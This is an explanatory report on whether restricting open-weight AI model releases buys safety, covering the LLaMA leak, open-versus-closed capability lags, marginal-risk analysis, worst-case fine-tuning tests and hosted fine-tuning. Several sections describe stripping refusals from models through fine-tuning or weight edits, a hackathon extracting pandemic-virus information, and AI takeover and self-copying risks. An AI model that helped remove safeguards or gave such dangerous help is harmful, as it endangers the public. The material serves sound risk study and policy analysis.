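Meta's restriction on the weights of its first LLaMA models held for about a week. Meta announced the models on February 24, 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On March 3 someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People then shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

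LLaMA was also a base model, and within weeks other people had tuned it to follow instructions. The leak is weak evidence about weights that stay on a company's own servers, because Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to many outsiders and relied on every one of them not to share the files. It does show how risky vetted access becomes when a lab hands out copies of the weights.

### How far behind are open models?

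A rule can also fail without a leak if a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equally good model. Two organisations have estimated how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

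The lag between open and closed models may be longer than four months in some comparisons. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so its score gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

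The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model it had tested by July 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran it on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

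AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the open models were catching up on hacking. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and the simulated networks have no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may have made them look slightly further behind than they were.

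The next gap could differ from both estimates. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would give the public an equivalent open model between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to exploit them.

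### How much time a partial rule buys

Suppose a developer reaches some dangerous ability first and, without a rule, would publish the weights a months later. Other developers, whom the rule doesn't bind, publish an equally able model L months after the ability first appears. Without the rule, the public gets the ability after a or L months, whichever is shorter. With the rule, it gets it after L months. The rule therefore buys

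L − min(a, L) months

which is the same as L − a, or zero if a is larger than L.

If a leading lab would otherwise publish its best model immediately, a rule against publication delays public access to the model's abilities by four months, using Epoch AI's figure of L = 4. With AISI's upper figure for hacking, the delay is seven months. If the lab would have waited three months anyway, the rule adds between one and four months. If a developer's model is no better than existing open ones, the rule causes no delay because the abilities are already public.

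OpenAI's gpt-oss belongs in that last group, at least for general ability. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. In May, DeepSeek had published a model that scored 142.2, and in July, Alibaba had published one that scored 145.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that withholding gpt-oss would have kept any general ability from the public.

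An American rule would also have withheld Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, while leaving the stronger GLM-5.2 online. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with other models on many tests. On one that involves working through a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent. On a difficult programming test, Inkling scored 54.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1.

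A rule limited to the United States would therefore matter mainly if a leading American lab wanted to publish its strongest model. Those labs currently keep such models private by choice, and the four-month gap exists without any law.

An agreement that included China would do much more, because the main way round it would then be to train a new model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5's score. If one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is

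5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4 million GPU-hours

or about $12 million at $3 per GPU-hour, before salaries, data and failed attempts. Many companies and nearly all governments could pay this, but a small group of criminals could not, and most of them wouldn't know how to spend it. By contrast, the two graduates who copied GPT-2 needed about $50,000. A broad restriction that every capable developer followed could therefore keep a model from amateurs for much longer than four months, though falling costs would eventually end the protection.

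The hardest part of restricting the publication of weights is getting everyone to comply. A country whose companies are behind has a reason to let them publish their weights, since free models win users from the leaders. It is also hard to see how an agreement would bind a developer that has trained a model in secret and is willing to publish it anonymously.

A delay of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Software companies can repair many flaws in four months, although many of their customers will not install the repairs. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Once an open model arrives, it may be cheaper to use than the closed model it matches. AISI estimates that a long simulated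 attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What hosting sites could add

People mostly get open models from a few websites, so governments could regulate the sites as well as the developers. In June 2022 Hugging Face, one of these sites, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had made by training one of EleutherAI's base models on posts from an abusive section of 4chan. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

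A site that removed every model with its refusals stripped out would inconvenience the many people who download such models instead of making them. Some would give up, mostly the least determined and least skilled. The others could download the original model, which the site would still offer, and strip out the refusals in minutes with a free program. They could also get an altered copy through BitTorrent, which people used to share LLaMA.

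Sites could instead refuse to list a powerful new model until its developer had tested it with the refusals removed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Nobody could examine them all, but a site could check the small number that are both large and new. This would delay an ordinary company that wants customers to find its model, but not a company with its own website in a country without such a rule.

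For the largest models, restricting the businesses that run them may work better than restricting the sites that store them. Even compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory, which takes eight of one common type of data-centre chip. Renting eight at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour. A determined person can do that, but most people will pay a company that already runs the model. Such companies could refuse to run altered versions and could watch for misuse, much as OpenAI can with its own models. This would give no control over smaller models that run on a laptop.

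Hosting limits therefore give some protection against casual misuse, and they can slow the spread of a model that someone has published by mistake. They give very little protection against a person who has planned an attack and is willing to spend a week looking for a copy.

### What to compare a release with

A restriction only prevents the harm that a release would have added. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In symbols,

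marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not

If a model's weights were withheld, people would still have search engines, textbooks, hosted models and every open model that already exists. Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to specify the threat, establish how much of it already exists and how well current defences work, and show what risk the open model adds. They also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and what the analysis assumes. When they applied these questions to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk was.

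Gopal and colleagues' 2023 paper *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* describes a hackathon in which participants pretended to be malicious and tried to find out how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Each participant could question the 70B Llama 2 model both with and without its safeguards. The version with safeguards usually refused to help. The researchers judged that the other version gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

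This was good evidence that people can make a published model answer such questions, which the experiments on refusals had also found. But critics pointed out that no group of participants had attempted the same task without a language model. The information was already scattered across the internet, so some people might have found it with a search engine. They might also have done much worse, because a model can collect and explain material that a beginner would not know to look for. Without a comparison group, the hackathon gives no estimate of marginal risk.

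The hackathon also didn't test whether anyone could do the laboratory work. But Gopal and colleagues were mostly warning about future models, and models have since become far more capable than Llama 2.

### Worst-case tests before release

OpenAI made a more careful comparison before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

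They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a science test. Then they trained it further in each of the two subjects and let it browse the web for the biology tests. This goes well beyond the Llama 2 experiments, in which researchers removed refusals but did not try to teach the model anything new.

On one biology test with written answers, the published version scored zero because it refused every question. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, the model did better than human experts. A company that had tested only the published version would have learned nothing from its score about what the model knew. The altered model did less well on other tests, and it remained clearly worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though they had trained it specifically for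 this.

They compared the result with two kinds of model:

- OpenAI's own hosted model o3, in a version without refusals, was better on three of the four biology tests and one point worse on the other. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about level.
- The best open models of the time were generally a little weaker in biology. The altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing on SecureBio's tests. On most of OpenAI's own tests, some existing open model was already about as good as gpt-oss before the extra biology training.

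The altered model also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at that level can give beginners meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not change much, and OpenAI published it.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same extra training or tools as gpt-oss, so the rivals' scores understate their true worst case. gpt-oss therefore probably added even less marginal risk than the comparison suggests.

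The conclusion about absolute risk is weaker, because it depends on o3 being safe enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2025 that there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3, used to its full potential, could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. If that much doubt about o3 is justified, it is not very reassuring that a model is somewhat less capable than o3. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, partly with tests that outsiders can't run, although it did bring in SecureBio.

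OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by using about half as much of several biology-related datasets in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount and found no substantial effect. This result is compatible with that of *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all such material, because halving it is a much milder change.

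Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on Inkling with its refusals suppressed, but the model card gives no figures for it, so readers have to trust the company's judgment that publishing Inkling added no material risk. That judgment is plausible because Inkling scored below GLM-5.2 on nearly all the ordinary tests given to both, but a model with average general ability can still be unusually good at one dangerous task. The company acknowledges in the card that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that businesses add their own filters.

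Both tests compared one release with what was available that month. Their results will not apply to a stronger model, and OpenAI's hacking results predate the jump that AISI observed in April 2026.

### Removing refusals matters more in larger models

Whether a restriction gains more as models grow depends partly on what the refusals are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in tuned models from the Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They defined

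effective dangerous capability = share of expert questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests obeyed

and called the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. The expert questions are the harmless multiple-choice ones from WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues also used.

On the biology questions, the smallest model got about 55 percent right and the largest about 85 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed this. It changed obedience enormously: most of the original models obeyed fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, and the altered ones up to 95 percent. If 5 and 95 percent applied to every size, the figures would be:

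| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 | 0.77 |

With safeguards, the large model looks hardly more dangerous than the small one, and the difference appears only when someone removes the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that testing open-weight models with their safeguards in place is misleading. In 2025 they found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards.

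The table probably understates how much size matters, because random guessing gets 25 percent of these questions right. Corrected for guessing, the small model's score is 40 percent ((55 − 25) ÷ 75) and the large one's is 80 percent. Fine-tuning made the altered models' answers to harmless questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller declines in the larger models. Direct edits to the weights caused almost no loss.

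Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but two families are a small sample. Multiplying the two shares assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger. The safety gap measures how much a developer's refusals conceal, while marginal risk, the harm that publishing adds, depends on what people could do anyway. Still, the gap suggests that a rule for open weights should apply to large models first.

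### When would publishing cost more lives than it saves?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt estimated that publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thought these models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

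If the increase is exactly 0.1 percent, the expected number of deaths is 30 million × 0.001 = 30,000. Reaching 100,000 from such pandemics alone would require an increase of about 0.33 percent. Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain, mostly because it depends on how many people are both willing to attempt such an attack and slightly competent. One reader objected that terrorists seldom choose the most destructive methods already available to them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought a few attempts would be enough to justify such a small probability.

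His estimate also assumes a favourable alternative to publication, in which nobody publishes such a model and hosted models have good safeguards. A rule that binds only some developers merely postpones the danger. A four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives in expectation (100,000 × 4/12) and a seven-month delay about 58,000, in total rather than per year.

He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, for a total cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Even so, he concluded that publishing models at this level was probably worth it.

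His reason is that he expects much worse from later AI systems. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 percent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average across all the outcomes he considered. He thinks open weights reduce this danger, because researchers outside the companies can study the models and the public learns what AI can do. With 8 billion people alive, 20 percent is 1.6 billion deaths. To make up for 100,000, a year of open publication has to lower that figure by only

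100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 1/16,000

This makes Greenblatt's conclusion easier to understand but also easier to doubt, because no one can measure an effect of one part in 16,000 on the risk of an AI takeover. If open weights increased that risk by the same amount, the argument would count against publishing them. Greenblatt mentions that they could increase it, for instance by helping outsiders build more capable systems. For someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely than he does, the 100,000 deaths would be the deciding factor.

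Another reader thought Greenblatt had overestimated how much open models help research, because safety researchers had barely used the largest ones and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, restricting the largest models would hinder little research. Greenblatt replied that people did use models with 70 billion weights, but he thought there was a substantial chance that further open models wouldn't matter. He also said that the benefit of open models would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access.

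He expected publishing weights to become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that speed up the design of new biological weapons, but thought publishing them would probably be bad too. For less capable models, he wanted developers to remove virology from the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He also wanted them to campaign for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, which he thought could eliminate most of the danger from amateurs at that stage.

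He would not campaign for publication, which he called "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and that an impartial body should decide instead.

### If hosted models can be fine-tuned too

In April 2026 Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that restricting weights addresses the wrong problem. Qi and colleagues had removed the refusals from Llama 2, and also from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. Santana Gomes therefore considers fine-tuning the real weakness. Because many hosted models also allow it, he expects a rule about publication to leave that weakness in place.

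*Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could also remove refusals from the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. But a company that hosts a model can still watch for misuse and withdraw access after a customer has fine-tuned it. It also holds the training examples and can check them. If it finds a new way of removing refusals, it can block that method for everyone the same day, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. The customer never gets a file to pass on, so each new misuser has to get past the company separately.

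A company can have these powers and use them badly, as the experiments on hosted fine-tuning showed. So Gomes's objection is a good argument for extending a broad restriction to fine-tuning services, rather than for publishing the weights. The extension would include checks on what customers train and what they do with the result, and publishing the weights would give up those checks altogether.

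Gomes's stronger argument is that people would turn to other sources. Citing other researchers, he reports that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer GPUs there. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If Western companies stopped publishing, people in those countries would have to send their data to a foreign company or use models from developers outside Western regulation. Some would also turn to unofficial copies. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

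His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both show that people get round restrictions, but neither concerns weights. He is probably right about ordinary uses, since Chinese open models are already better than American ones and someone who wants a translation tool will choose one of those. His argument matters less for a model that could help start a pandemic, because even a rule that many people evade might stop the few who would do the most damage.

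Gomes proposes controlling the chips instead, with hardware that can prove which computations it has performed and limits on large jobs that lack such proof. This might help detect someone training or running a very large model in secret. It would do little to stop people removing a model's refusals, which takes minutes on one GPU, unless nearly every chip in the world recorded even its smallest jobs. Existing chips have no such feature, and people would have good reason to object to machines that report every job they run.
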